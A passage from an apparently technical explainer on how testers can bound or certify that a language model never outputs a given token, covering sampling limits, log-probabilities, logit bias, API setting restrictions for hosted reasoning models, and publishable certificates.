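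QLD and GA-AMLS provide no such prompt. They can assign a positive probability to hidden states that no prompt produces, as the example with four hidden states shows. QLD can even combine parts into a hidden state whose length the final normalisation can never produce. GA-AMLS avoids this by applying the normalisation to every vector it tries, but the resulting vector may still be one that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

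For an unargmaxable token, the true probability is exactly zero under every prompt distribution, ties aside. Neither sampling nor extrapolation can prove this. The bell-curve baseline would give even token D in the toy model a positive probability, because a bell curve never reaches zero. QLD would fail at step 3, because no vector makes D win, and GA-AMLS would never reach its final threshold. A tester who sees either failure should run the linear programme, which can supply a certificate.

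Even if a token's true probability is zero under one distribution of prompts, the model may still be able to output it, because the distribution may leave out the prompts that produce it. Only a distribution that gives every prompt a positive probability avoids this problem. But if exactly one full-length GPT-2 prompt produced the token, the probability of drawing that prompt uniformly at random from all such prompts would be about $10^{-4814}$, which the estimates described here couldn't distinguish from zero.

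### Models available only through an interface

The $3/n$ rule also works for a hosted model, as long as the service doesn't change during the test. If the service samples its outputs, the limit applies to the chance of sampling the token, not to greedy decoding. The tester also needs to know whether the model produced a string as one token or several, and can't tell this from the text of a reply.

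Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens. At temperature 1, with no filtering, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the tester can see how far the target's logit was below the top token's. If the target has a probability of $10^{-8}$ after a given prompt, the tester can read this from a single reply instead of drawing about 100 million samples. Services often list only the most probable tokens, but if the target isn't listed, its probability is at most that of the last token listed.

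Log-probabilities don't improve the limit for untested prompts, though. Suppose the target token's probability is below one in a million on each of 1,000 random prompts. With 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of prompts could still give it a higher probability, perhaps close to one. The 95% upper limit on its overall rate is therefore about 0.3%, the same as if you had sampled 1,000 replies and never seen the token.

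Another setting, the *logit bias*, lets users add a constant to a chosen token's logit before decoding. A large enough bias gives any token the highest logit, even an unargmaxable one. At the hidden state (0.2, 0.1), for example, D's logit in the toy model is 0.05 and A's is 0.4, so adding more than 0.35 to D's logit forces the model to output D. Such an output shows that the service can return the token's ID, but not that any prompt would produce the token without the bias. Under greedy decoding, the smallest bias that works shows how far the target's logit was below the highest logit on that prompt.

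OpenAI's newest models restrict these tests. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the available settings depend on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models. According to LiteLLM, a software library for calling models from many providers, users should leave the temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects it. In 2025, Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed temperature, log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models. In a user's test reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the now deprecated gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a temperature and a logit bias but not log-probabilities.

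Reasoning models write intermediate text before the answer, and the service may hide it, so the target could appear there without the tester seeing it. OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra. A tester can send a trial request to find out which other settings a model accepts.

Replies to a finite set of tested prompts cannot prove that a token is unspeakable, because another model could give the same replies and still output the token on an untested prompt. A proof requires information about the model itself. If the token is unargmaxable, the output layer's weights can be enough, as can an exact reconstruction of them in unknown coordinates. Otherwise, the proof must also cover the layers that turn prompts into hidden states.

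A provider could publish a certificate for an unargmaxable token without releasing the whole model, since a certificate uses only a small part of the output layer. Anyone could check the certificate's arithmetic, but outsiders would have to trust that its vectors came from the deployed model.
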